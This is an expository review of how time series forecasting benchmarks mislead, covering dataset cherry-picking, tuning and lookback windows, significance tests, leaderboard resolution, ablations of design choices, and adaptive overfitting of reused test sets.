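Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much a researcher can improve a method's rank by choosing the datasets, in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*. They ran 13 forecasting methods, from classical ones to recent neural networks, on 13 datasets. They ranked the methods on subsets of these datasets and recorded the best rank each method could reach. They measured error with the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which divides each absolute error by the average size of the forecast and the actual value.

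Six of the 13 methods (46%) ranked first on at least one of the 715 possible choices of four datasets from 13, and ten (77%) ranked in the top three on at least one. Roque and colleagues emphasise the result for four datasets because, they say, most studies report that many. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

These figures describe what a determined researcher could achieve, not how often anyone does it. A method counts among the 46% even if only one of the 715 choices favours it. Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" for any small, unrepresentative selection, whether deliberate or random. Someone with a limited computing budget may pick four datasets innocently and still get a misleading winner.

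Choosing which datasets to report can make even a worthless method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* showed this in 2018 using a large collection of datasets for classifying time series, a different task from forecasting. The paper tests an invented method that discards the first quarter of every series before comparing the rest. The method beat the standard one on all twenty datasets selected for reporting, but it was plainly no improvement on the full archive.

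A fixed standard collection makes it harder for a paper to report only the datasets that favour its model, because readers notice when one of the nine datasets is missing. Critics of the standard datasets tend to overlook this advantage. But if the collection as a whole favours one kind of model, everyone who uses it will get the same biased ranking.

*Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ranking of models can change sharply with the choice of datasets. The researchers tested ten versions of six models on seven of the standard datasets and on six simulated physical and biological systems, such as a double pendulum. On the standard datasets, the usual version of Crossformer, a Transformer that combines information from different channels, had the worst mean rank of the ten, 8.14. On the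 simulated systems it had the best, 1.50, and DLinear had the worst, 9.83. The researchers chose systems whose channels strongly influence one another, so few real datasets will change the ranking this much.

### Tuning and the lookback window

A model's score also depends on how thoroughly its settings were tuned. In tests by Brigato and colleagues, DLinear's MSE on Weather at horizon 96 fell 15%, from 0.198 with default settings to 0.168 after a search for better ones. Earlier papers had reported a similar drop of about 10%.

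TSLib's developers ran their own comparison twice, and tuning changed the winner. With the same settings for every model, iTransformer had the lowest average MSE at 0.342, followed by N-BEATS at 0.371 and PatchTST at 0.373. After they tuned each model separately, PatchTST led with 0.305, followed by N-BEATS at 0.313 and iTransformer at 0.317. Tuning reduced PatchTST's error by 18% but iTransformer's by only 7%.

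Much of this effect comes from the lookback window. Many papers give every model 96 steps, a convention that Abdelmalak and colleagues trace to iTransformer. This gives every model the same information, but it can disadvantage models designed for longer windows. The DLinear paper had already reported that the model fits poorly with fewer than 336 steps, and the PatchTST paper used 336 or 512.

Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned the lookback window along with other settings. For each model, dataset and horizon, they tried 20 combinations of settings, with windows of 96, 192, 336, 512 or 720 steps, and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They compared *channel-independent* models, which forecast each channel only from its own past, with *channel-dependent* models, which also use the other channels. A window of 96 steps was best for channel-independent models in only 11% of cases, while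 channel-dependent models did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55% of cases. Fixing the window at 96 therefore tends to handicap channel-independent models more. With tuned windows, the channel-independent PatchTST had the best mean rank of the ten versions, 2.14, and iTransformer's was 5.86.

Changing the window can also reverse the ranking of two models of the same kind. On Weather at horizon 96, Crossformer clearly beat TimeMixer with a window of 96 steps but lost to it with a window of 336, although both used information from all the channels.

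Some papers tune only their own model. Abdelmalak and colleagues describe one that tried windows of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 steps for its own method but kept 96 for every rival. Papers still use the 96-step convention. *One Step Closer to Ground Truth* (June 2026) tests on eight of the standard datasets with the window fixed at 96, following iTransformer.

A fixed window shows which model forecasts best when only 96 past values are available, which could matter for a newly installed sensor. It can't show which model is best for someone with thousands of past values, and all nine standard datasets except Illness have that many.

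### When careful studies disagree

Tuning every model properly makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't guarantee that another group will get the same numbers. Brigato and colleagues and Abdelmalak and colleagues both tuned the lookback window and both averaged over the same four horizons. Six datasets appear in both studies:

| Dataset | PatchTST, Brigato and colleagues | PatchTST, Abdelmalak and colleagues | DLinear, Brigato and colleagues | DLinear, Abdelmalak and colleagues |
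|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.414 | 0.422 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| ETTh2 | 0.379 | 0.365 | 0.485 | 0.507 |
| ETTm1 | 0.394 | 0.356 | 0.403 | 0.359 |
| ETTm2 | 0.156 | 0.258 | 0.151 | 0.289 |
| Electricity | 0.164 | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Weather | 0.225 | 0.245 | 0.244 | 0.289 |

On ETTm2 and Electricity, the better model differs between the two studies. On Weather, DLinear's scores in the two studies differ by 18%, which is more than the gap between PatchTST and DLinear in the first study.

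Tuning is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the ETTm2 scores. The two groups probably split or scaled the data differently. Their comparisons can still be fair, because each study tested all its models on the same data. But if a paper copied PatchTST's score from one study and DLinear's from the other, the difference would reflect data preparation more than the models. Brigato and colleagues checked their scores against published ones, but they averaged the four ETT datasets first, which can hide a discrepancy in one of them.

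The "drop-last" fault is another reason to distrust copied scores. In the test by Qiu and colleagues, it could change PatchTST's error on ETTh2 from 0.420 to 0.348. A new model with a true error of 0.40 would beat the first score and lose to the second. *XCTFormer* (2026) reports that newer code usually keeps the last batch and weights each batch by its size. This fixes new scores, but older ones are still used, and *XCTFormer* itself takes many of its baseline scores from earlier papers.

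### Significance tests across datasets

Researchers can use a statistical test to check whether differences in rank are larger than luck would produce, but few forecasting papers do. Brigato and colleagues demonstrated two such tests on their own model, iPatch, which adds a PatchTST-style treatment of time to iTransformer. iPatch brought their comparison to six models and had the best mean rank and the second-lowest average MSE, 0.604. By the field's usual standards, they could have presented it as a new leader.

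The *Friedman test* compares several models at once. If $N$ is the number of datasets, $k$ the number of models, $R_j$ the mean rank of model $j$ and $\bar{R}=(k+1)/2$ the middle rank, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N\sum_{j=1}^{k}(R_j-\bar{R})^2}{k(k+1)}.$$

The statistic is zero if all the mean ranks are equal and grows as they differ more. Here the mean ranks were 3.07 for iPatch, 3.43 for TimeXer, 3.50 for PatchTST, 3.57 for TimeMixer, and 3.71 for both DLinear and iTransformer. With the unrounded ranks, the squared distances from the middle rank of 3.5 add up to 0.286, so with $N=14$ and $k=6$ the statistic is 4 × 0.286, or about 1.14. If the six models were equally good, the statistic would average 5. The p-value is 0.95, so equally good models would show differences at least this large 95% of the time.

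The *sign test* compares two models by counting the datasets on which each has the lower error. If they are equally good, each dataset is like a coin toss. Brigato and colleagues found one significant result among all the pairs: iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets, for which they give a p-value of 0.05. The exact two-sided value is slightly higher:

$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{14}{11}+\binom{14}{12}+\binom{14}{13}+\binom{14}{14}}{2^{14}}=2\times\frac{470}{16{,}384}\approx 0.057.$$

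The result just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test, which gives 0.029, is defensible because the researchers designed iPatch to improve on iTransformer. But six models form 15 pairs, and with that many comparisons a result like this can easily arise by chance. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by 15, which gives 0.86 for the two-sided test and 0.43 for the one-sided test.

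The datasets also aren't independent, as coin tosses would be. ETTm1 and ETTm2 contain the same readings as ETTh1 and ETTh2, taken more often, and iPatch won on all four. Counting each electricity transformer once leaves nine wins in 12 and a p-value of 0.15. Some of the wins were also tiny, such as 0.8489 against 0.8493 on AustraliaRainfall. iTransformer won on fewer datasets but had the lower average MSE because it did much better on MotorImagery. The evidence that iPatch is an improvement is therefore weak, which fits the researchers' broader point that such claims are hard to establish.

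However, failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that the models are equally good. With 14 datasets, a model must win at least 12 for an exact two-sided p-value below 0.05. A model that is better on 70% of all the datasets a forecaster might meet would win 12 or more of 14 only about 16% of the time, so the test would usually miss a real and useful advantage. With the nine standard datasets a model needs eight wins, and with seven datasets it must win all of them. PatchTST's lead in the study by Abdelmalak and colleagues doesn't meet this standard, because it won on four datasets, lost on two and tied on one against the runner-up, a channel-independent version of a network called TSMixer.

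### Objections to the "no champion" finding

Brigato and colleagues expect critics to say that their searches may have missed the best settings. They reply that this would only confirm how easily small changes in the set-up alter a ranking. This reply is weak because it would let them count almost any result as support. If a more thorough search consistently put one model first, that model would be a champion. Their better evidence is that they repeated the search independently on some of the datasets and mostly got the same forecast errors, except for PatchTST on BeijingAir and TimeXer on BenzeneConcentration.

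They answer the objection that they tested only a few recent models by saying they wanted to examine the claims of steady progress among exactly those models. The 2026 version addresses it more directly by adding models from other families.

A third criticism is that some models may consistently do best on particular datasets. Brigato and colleagues accept this but say that success in a narrow setting doesn't make a model generally superior. This seems right, but it makes "no champion" a more limited finding than it sounds. For example, iTransformer has a large advantage on MotorImagery and could be the right choice for a user with similar data. The researchers recommend looking for more datasets that separate the models, since only MotorImagery and BenzeneConcentration did so clearly.

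### Leaderboards with more datasets

Leaderboards for foundation models use more datasets than most papers do, which might make their rankings firmer. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) calculated what they call the *resolution* of six of these leaderboards. Resolution is the smallest true difference between models that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, or about three standard errors.

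GIFT-Eval, the board with the most entries, ranks 128 entries by their mean rank on 97 tasks. The tasks come from only 28 datasets, and results on the same dataset tend to be correlated, so Sikder and Pillutla treat each dataset as one piece of evidence. On that basis, the board can detect only differences of at least 6.8 rank places. The typical gap between neighbours in the top ten is 0.91 places, and the whole top ten spans 11. No neighbouring pair differs significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. GIFT-Eval would need about 48 times as many datasets to separate typical neighbours, because standard errors shrink only with the square root of the number of datasets.

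Mean ranks have another weakness on a public board: they depend on which other models are entered. Suppose model A beats model B on two datasets and B beats A on a third. Their mean ranks are 1.33 and 1.67, so A leads. Then two new models are added that do worse than both on the first two datasets but place between B and A on the third. A falls to fourth on that dataset and its mean rank becomes 2, so B now leads with 1.67, even though neither model has been rerun. On the four boards whose history Sikder and Pillutla could replay, new submissions reversed 43 pairs of top-ten entries in this way. A geometric mean of errors relative to a fixed baseline avoids this problem because each entry's score depends only on its own forecasts.

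The length of the input matters for foundation models too. Sikder and Pillutla ran four of them on 70 GIFT-Eval tasks, first with the input length in the board's reference code, then with only 512 steps. The shorter input raised the error by 15.3% for TimesFM-2.5 and for Toto, a model from the monitoring company Datadog, by 6.2% for Moirai-2.0, and by 2.7% for Chronos-Bolt, though the last increase was not significant. For comparison, the errors of the board's top ten models differ by 11.8% from best to worst. None of the six boards records how much history each model received.

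On the BOOM leaderboard, all nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten differed significantly when each of the 2,554 series was treated as independent. When Sikder and Pillutla instead grouped the series into 23 domains, only five of the nine pairs did. BOOM can therefore rank models more firmly than the other boards, but how much more firmly depends on how independent its series are.

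## Whether a gain comes from the new architecture

Most forecasting papers introduce a new component, such as a different form of attention, and argue that it works because the model containing it has the lowest error in the table. Even a firm lead wouldn't show that the component is responsible, because models from different papers usually differ in several ways at once. They may use different lookback windows or inputs, or share parameters between series differently, and any of these could explain the lower error. A much simpler method might also have done just as well if the comparison had included one.

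### A single linear layer

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, entered such a method. The leading models were then Transformers such as Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer. Their central operation, *attention*, combines the inputs using weights that depend on how the inputs relate to one another. Zeng and colleagues replaced the entire network with one matrix of fixed weights. If $x$ is a channel's lookback window of $L$ values and $H$ is the horizon, the forecast is

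$$\hat{y} = Wx, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{H\times L}.$$

Each forecast step is a weighted sum of past values, and all channels use the same weights. Two variants prepare the input first. NLinear subtracts the window's last value and adds it back to the forecast, so it forecasts changes from that value. DLinear splits the window into a 25-step moving average and a remainder, and applies a separate matrix to each.

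These are the mean squared errors at the shortest horizon, which is 24 weeks for Illness and 96 steps for the rest:

| Dataset | FEDformer | NLinear | DLinear | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.193 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 1.588 |
| Traffic | 0.587 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.217 | 0.182 | 0.176 | 0.259 |
| Exchange | 0.148 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Illness | 3.228 | 1.683 | 2.215 | 6.587 |
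| ETTh1 | 0.376 | 0.374 | 0.375 | 1.295 |
| ETTh2 | 0.346 | 0.277 | 0.289 | 0.432 |
| ETTm1 | 0.379 | 0.306 | 0.299 | 1.214 |
| ETTm2 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.266 |

NLinear had a lower MSE than FEDformer in all 36 combinations of dataset and horizon. The full results contain one Transformer score below NLinear's, 1.420 for Pyraformer on Illness. That score must be a misprint, because the MAE beside it is 2.012, and an MAE can't exceed the square root of the MSE, here 1.19.

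A linear layer can forecast a repeating pattern well because the pattern is easy to express as a weighted sum of past values. A weight of 1 on the value from 24 hours earlier gives the seasonal naive forecast, and spreading the weight over several days averages out some of the noise. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) reports that a linear mapping is also critical to the accuracy of more elaborate models, because it learns periodic patterns. It also reports that linear models do poorly on signals that don't repeat and on channels whose periods differ.

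Zeng and colleagues also suspected that attention was badly suited to time series, since it ignores the order of its inputs unless the designers supply positions separately. To test this, they shuffled the values in the lookback window. On ETTh1, the average error rose by 81% for the linear model, 73% for FEDformer and 57% for Autoformer, but only 2% for Informer. On Exchange, it rose by 27% for the linear model and hardly changed for the three Transformers. This is strong evidence that Informer makes little use of order. FEDformer and Autoformer did use it on ETTh1, where order carries more information than on Exchange.

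In another test, an *ablation* (an experiment that removes or replaces parts of a model), the researchers simplified Informer in stages, keeping the lookback window at 96 steps. On ETTh1 at horizon 96, the full model's error was 0.865. It fell to 0.613 when they replaced the attention layers with linear ones, to 0.454 when they removed most of the other parts, and to 0.400 when only a single linear layer was left. At horizon 720, the second stage raised the error from 0.902 to 1.051, but the single layer was always best. Because the window and data stayed the same, the ablation is better evidence about Informer's components than the main results are.

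### How much the longer window explains

In their main comparison, Zeng and colleagues gave their linear models 336 past steps, while the Transformers, whose scores they mostly copied from the FEDformer paper, had only 96. This is a serious weakness because the linear models' advantage could come from the longer window.

On some datasets, the gain comes largely from the new architecture. The ablation includes a linear model with a 96-step input window, the same length as FEDformer's. On ETTh1, the linear model's errors at the four horizons were 0.400, 0.438, 0.479 and 0.515, while FEDformer's were lower at 0.376, 0.420, 0.459 and 0.506. On Exchange, the linear model still won easily.

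Electricity and Traffic probably follow the ETTh1 pattern. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) ran DLinear with 96 input steps and got 0.195 on Electricity and 0.648 on Traffic. FEDformer's published scores are 0.193 and 0.587. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, but DLinear no longer has a large lead. One likely reason is that a 96-hour window doesn't reach back to the same weekday last week, while a 336-hour window covers exactly two weeks.

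Zeng and colleagues used unequal windows because the Transformers' errors stayed level or rose with longer windows, whereas the linear models improved a great deal. Their results support the claim that a linear layer made better use of a long history than the Transformers of 2022 did, but they don't show that attention is useless for forecasting.

### How PatchTST answered

Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) replied with PatchTST in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, which made long windows practical for a Transformer. PatchTST groups time steps into overlapping *patches* of 16, starting a new patch every 8 steps, and treats each patch as one input. A window of 336 steps becomes 42 patches. Since attention compares every input with every other, this cuts comparisons from 336² (112,896) to 42² (1,764). On Traffic, training time fell from 10,040 seconds to 464.

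PatchTST also forecasts each channel from its own past, with the same weights for all channels, as Zeng and colleagues' models do. Moretti and colleagues point out that forecasters already knew this approach as a global model.

Nie and colleagues changed some of these features separately on Traffic, at horizon 96:

| Model | Lookback window | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 336 | 0.597 |
| DLinear | 336 | 0.410 |
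| PatchTST without patches | 96 | 0.518 |
| PatchTST without patches, using every fourth value | 380 | 0.447 |
| PatchTST without patches | 336 | 0.397 |
| PatchTST | 336 | 0.367 |
| PatchTST, pretrained to fill in hidden patches | 336 | 0.349 |

The longer window reduced the error by 23%, from 0.518 to 0.397, and the patches reduced it by a further 8%. The model given every fourth value received 96 inputs, like the 96-step model, but they covered a period four times as long. Its error was 14% lower than the 96-step model's, so the longer history helped by itself.

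With input windows of equal length, the Transformer without patches was only 3% better than DLinear. Even this gain may not come from attention, because PatchTST rescales each window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which DLinear doesn't do.

Across eight datasets, PatchTST's MSE was 20% lower than the best results from earlier Transformers. PatchTST's developers ran three of the older models with six window lengths and kept the best scores, to avoid understating those models' performance. They used the standard nine datasets except Exchange, on which a naive forecast had beaten every Transformer.

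Among later models, iTransformer and Crossformer apply attention across channels, while TimeMixer uses no attention. If such different designs reach similar scores, something they have in common may affect their scores more than what each paper presents as new.

### Autoregression on the ETT datasets

Saqur and colleagues added a much older competitor, *autoregression*, which dates from the 1920s. It models each value as

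$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is unpredictable noise. The coefficients are estimated from past data. In its usual form, the method forecasts one step, treats that forecast as if it were an observation, and repeats until it reaches the horizon.

Their table covers four datasets and four horizons, 16 combinations in all. Some of the MSEs are:

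| Method | Source of score | ETTh1, 96 | ETTh1, 720 | ETTh2, 336 | ETTm1, 96 | ETTm2, 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | Not stated | 0.358 | 0.424 | 0.361 | 0.299 | 0.366 |
| PatchTST | Copied | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.427 | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| iTransformer | Copied | 0.386 | 0.503 | 0.428 | 0.334 | 0.412 |
| TimeMixer++ | Copied | 0.361 | 0.467 | 0.346 | 0.310 | 0.373 |
| MOMENT | Copied | 0.387 | 0.454 | 0.369 | 0.293 | 0.363 |
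| TTM-A | Another group's rerun | 0.363 | 0.442 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.369 |
| SparseTSF | Rerun by Saqur and colleagues | 0.363 | 0.424 | 0.360 | – | – |

Autoregression beat PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeMixer in all 16 combinations of dataset and horizon, and it beat TimeMixer++, a 2025 successor to TimeMixer, in 14. It lost to the foundation model MOMENT at every horizon on ETTm1, and to TTM-A, another foundation model, at every horizon on ETTh2 and ETTm1. A version of autoregression that selects its own settings had the lowest error of any method in only one combination, ETTh1 at horizon 96, with an error of 0.357. Autoregression is therefore competitive with the deep models here, but it is not the best overall.

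Saqur and colleagues reran only SparseTSF and DLinear. They copied the specialised networks' scores from the TimeMixer++ paper and the foundation models' scores from a second paper, and they gave no source for the autoregression rows. Copied scores can mislead, since their rerun of SparseTSF on ETTh2 at horizon 720 got 0.383, while the original paper reported 0.307.

The copied PatchTST scores also look poor beside those that Abdelmalak and colleagues got after tuning the model. Averaged over the four horizons, the results compare as follows:

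| Dataset | Autoregression | PatchTST, copied | PatchTST, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.396 | 0.507 | 0.422 |
| ETTh2 | 0.340 | 0.391 | 0.365 |
| ETTm1 | 0.357 | 0.402 | 0.356 |
| ETTm2 | 0.255 | 0.290 | 0.258 |

Autoregression beats the copied scores by 11–22% but the tuned ones by at most 7%, and on ETTm1 that smaller lead disappears. Still, a method with only a handful of coefficients roughly equals a well-tuned Transformer on these four datasets.

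Early Transformer papers compared their models only with methods that forecast one step at a time. Zeng and colleagues suspected that the Transformers won because they forecast the whole horizon directly, which stops errors from accumulating. But in Saqur and colleagues' table, the ETTm1 scores for autoregression and DLinear, a direct method, never differ by more than 0.001, even at 720 steps. If the autoregression in that table forecasts one step at a time, as is usual, accumulating errors did little harm on that dataset.

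### The naive forecast on exchange rates

On Exchange, the Transformers lost to the naive forecast, which has no parameters at all. These are the MSEs that Zeng and colleagues report:

| Horizon in days | Naive forecast | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.081 |
| 192 | 0.167 | 0.271 | 0.300 | 1.204 | 0.157 |
| 336 | 0.305 | 0.460 | 0.509 | 1.672 | 0.305 |
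| 720 | 0.823 | 1.195 | 1.447 | 2.478 | 0.643 |

On exchange rates, the naive forecast, which repeats the latest value, had an error 31–45% below that of FEDformer, the best Transformer. If daily changes in a rate are unpredictable, the latest value is the best available forecast, and any pattern a network learned from the training period only adds error. Zeng and colleagues likewise attribute the Transformers' larger errors to overfitting to sudden changes in the training data.

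Among the linear models, NLinear also lost to the naive forecast at all four horizons. DLinear clearly won at 720 days, but this is weak evidence because the test period is short for that horizon.

At 96 days, the naive forecast is more accurate than both FEDformer and Autoformer. A comparison that leaves it out shows only that FEDformer's error is 25% lower than Autoformer's, which looks like substantial progress. Saqur and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Bergmeir and others that the naive forecast beat every network in a series of papers on exchange rates. The networks in those papers forecast about two years of daily rates and were compared only with other networks.

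### Four design choices that papers mix together

Strong baselines can show that a component is unnecessary, but they can't show which part of a successful model is responsible for its success. Moretti and colleagues argue that researchers need to separate four design choices:

- **Sharing of parameters:** whether the model is local, global or a *hybrid* that shares most parameters but has some for each series.
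- **Preparation and extra inputs:** how the model rescales its data, and whether it receives information such as the hour and the day of the week.
- **Processing over time:** how the model relates past steps to future ones. This is what most papers present as their contribution.
- **Processing across series:** whether and how the model uses other series.

The researchers varied these choices on Electricity, Weather, Traffic and Solar, training each network three times. To make a global model into a hybrid, they added an *embedding* for each series, a short list of learned numbers that the model receives along with the series' values. These are the MSEs at horizon 96:

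| Dataset | iTransformer, global | iTransformer, hybrid | TimeMixer, global | TimeMixer, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.154 | 0.139 | 0.180 | 0.151 |
| Weather | 0.170 | 0.154 | 0.178 | 0.164 |
| Traffic | 0.409 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.464 |
| Solar | 0.197 | 0.189 | 0.367 | 0.366 |

Series-specific parameters reduced iTransformer's error by 10% on Electricity and raised it by 6% on Traffic. Both changes are far larger than the variation between runs. Moretti and colleagues expect the effect to depend on how alike the series are. Electricity's clients may have different habits. Traffic's 862 sensors all measure the same thing on similar roads, so separate parameters there probably give the model more chances to fit noise. A practical drawback of hybrids is that they have no embedding for a series that was absent from training.

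The original iTransformer is global and the original TimeMixer is a hybrid. A leaderboard that ran both as published would put TimeMixer slightly ahead on Electricity, at 0.151 against 0.154. But iTransformer is better when both are global and when both are hybrids. If $E$ is a model's error and $s$ and $s'$ are two settings for everything except the architecture, then

$$E(\text{new},s')-E(\text{old},s)=\big[E(\text{new},s)-E(\text{old},s)\big]+\big[E(\text{new},s')-E(\text{new},s)\big].$$

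The leaderboard gives only the left side. With iTransformer as the old model, TimeMixer as the new one, and the change from global to hybrid as the change of setting, the numbers are

$$-0.003 = 0.026 + (-0.029).$$

The new architecture made the forecasts worse, but the series-specific parameters improved them by more. A controlled comparison measures the two effects separately and can also show that they interact. TimeMixer's disadvantage is 0.026 when both models are global but 0.012 when both are hybrids, so no single figure describes the architecture's effect. Moretti and colleagues kept the other settings identical rather than tuning each version, so tuning might change the exact sizes of these effects.

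Calendar inputs can matter as much. Without them, iTransformer's error rose from 0.409 to 0.444 on Traffic and from 0.154 to 0.167 on Electricity. Papers routinely rank the original iTransformer, which receives calendar information, alongside the original PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer, which don't. Calendar inputs don't always help. When they were added to Chronos-2, a foundation model, its error on ETTm1 rose from 0.919 to 5.667 with only 96 past steps but fell from 0.342 to 0.314 with 720.

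### What remains when the other choices are equal

Moretti and colleagues next gave a set of tuned networks the same extra inputs and the same mix of shared and series-specific parameters, and compared how they process time. They included deliberately simple networks, such as a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a plain feed-forward network without attention, and ordinary linear regressions. At horizon 96, the MSEs were:

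| Model | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.376 | 0.194 |
| Standard Transformer | 0.129 | 0.149 | 0.362 | 0.203 |
| PatchTST | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.345 | 0.197 |
| TimeMixer | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.373 | 0.199 |
| DLinear | 0.140 | 0.173 | 0.407 | 0.246 |
| Linear regression, local | 0.134 | 0.144 | 0.426 | 0.223 |

The MLP nearly matches the specialised designs on three of the datasets. On Weather, a separate linear regression for each channel had the lowest MSE at every horizon of the models compared, though not the lowest MAE. Weather's channels record different quantities, such as temperature and humidity, so it makes sense that they need different weights. A recurrent network's error on Electricity is reported inconsistently, as 0.147 in one table and 0.127 in another, and the lower figure would move it from last place to second.

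In the most direct test of a component, Moretti and colleagues replaced iTransformer's attention across channels, the feature that distinguishes it from earlier Transformers, with a feed-forward layer that can't combine channels. With 96 past steps as input and a horizon of 96, the MSE barely changed on Electricity (0.148 to 0.149) and Weather (0.171 in both cases), and it fell on Traffic (0.393 to 0.390) and Solar (0.208 to 0.194). Over all the windows and horizons they tried, the version without attention had a lower MSE in 35 of 48 cases, a higher one in 10 and the same in 3.

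A leaderboard could not have shown this, because iTransformer's score is the same whether or not its attention helps. The ablation has limits too. Five of the ten cases where attention did better used the longest window, 720 steps, so attention may need more history to be useful. It may also need series that influence one another more strongly. Crossformer came first on Abdelmalak and colleagues' simulated physical systems, whose channels strongly influence one another.

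### A model card for forecasting

Some of these design choices are hard to find, even for a careful reader. Moretti and colleagues had to read TimeMixer's code to discover that its series-specific parameters are in the step that rescales the data. They propose that every paper include a *forecasting model card*, a one-page form that lists the length of the lookback window, how the model handles missing values, whether it can forecast unseen series, what it does under each of the four headings, and how the amount of computation grows with the length and number of the series.

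Their example card for PatchTST lists a window of 336 steps, a global model that can forecast new series, two kinds of rescaling, no calendar inputs, attention over patches, and no use of other series. A reader who compared it with a card for iTransformer would see that the models differ in far more than their attention. The card doesn't correct for those differences, but it can help researchers plan the controlled experiments they would still have to run.

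One objection is that researchers don't need to isolate the effect of each component, because fair contests between complete models have driven progress elsewhere. Moretti and colleagues cite ImageNet in image recognition, CASP in protein structure prediction, and the M competitions, which showed the value of global models. They accept that such contests have merit, especially where components are hard to separate, but argue that the results are brittle and that designers can't learn from them what to build next. Both points seem right, because a company choosing between two finished models can test them on its own data, but a researcher who wants to reuse a component needs to know whether it helped.

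Moretti and colleagues also call the field's progress "tangible in many applications", and their results support this. With the same window and extra inputs, PatchTST's error was 11–20% below DLinear's on all four datasets, so networks did improve on the linear models of 2022. Attention accounts for only part of that improvement, because the plain MLP achieved about three-quarters of it on Electricity, half on Traffic, and all of it on Weather and Solar.

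## What repeated use does to a test set

Controlled experiments can separate the effects of a model's components, but they still measure errors on test periods that researchers have used for years. Researchers can fit models to these periods without training on them. They check a model's test score, change the model, check again, and publish the version with the lowest error. Others copy what worked and do the same. Over time, published models may come to suit the peculiarities of one test period and have lower errors on it than on new data of the same kind. Statisticians call this *adaptive overfitting*, because researchers adapt each new model to earlier results.

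Adaptive overfitting can occur without leakage, that is, even when the training data contain no test values or copies of them. Information about the test period then reaches the model only through test scores and the decisions researchers base on them.

Some of this certainly happens in forecasting. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) describes "peeking" at the test set to tune settings as a common problem in earlier work and cites five papers. Its own first results also use the lookback window that did best on the test set. Choosing the window on validation data instead increased the simple network's lead over competing models.

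Even a researcher who looks at the test score only once isn't fully independent of the test set. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) calls benchmarks "stateful" because each new attempt draws on earlier published results. For example, a patch length copied from a successful paper may have been chosen by looking at test scores.

Picking the model version with the best test score exaggerates its accuracy, even if no version is better than the others. Suppose there are 200 equally good versions, and chance features of the test period shift each one's measured error independently, with a standard deviation of 1%. On average, the version with the best score will look about 2.7% better than it really is.

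### The bound for models fixed in advance

If researchers choose all their models before seeing any test results, a standard calculation limits how misleading the scores can be. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give it for losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of images that a model labels wrongly. For one model and $n$ independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured loss differs from the true loss by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. For $k$ models, the probability that at least one score is this far off is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $2ke^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Setting this equal to a small tolerated risk $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

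$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of the $k$ models' scores is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. The bound $\varepsilon$ grows slowly with the number of models because $k$ appears inside a logarithm. With 10,000 test cases and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.014 for one model, 0.021 for 200 and 0.030 for a million.

### Why adaptive choice weakens the bound

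Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a model that doesn't depend on the test cases. A model that researchers design in response to earlier test scores does depend on them, so the inequality doesn't apply to it.

An extreme example shows how badly the bound can fail when models are built using earlier test scores. Suppose a test consists of 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are pure chance, so every method's true accuracy is 50%. Someone submits 200 lists of random guesses and sees the score of each. They flip every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then combine all 200 lists by majority vote. Each list is now very slightly better than chance on these questions, and the vote adds up these advantages. The combined list will score about 54.5%. That is 4.5 percentage points above its true accuracy, more than twice the 2.1 points that the bound allows for 200 fixed models.

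The excess grows roughly with $\sqrt{k/n}$, so it no longer depends on the number of attempts, $k$, only through a logarithm. No honest researcher would submit random guesses, but combining every change that lowered the test error into one model works in a similar way.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a method for safely reusing a test set. Researchers can use the training data freely but can access the test set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. If a model's training and test scores are close, the algorithm only confirms this. If they differ, it returns the test score with random noise added. Researchers learn so little about the test cases that the number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the number of test cases, as long as few queries reveal overfitting. The guarantee holds only if the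 cases are independent.

Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With losses between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.01, the published best can improve only about 100 times, however many models people submit. For $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the Ladder's error grows at most with $(\log(k)/n)^{1/3}$, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's can grow with $\sqrt{k}$.

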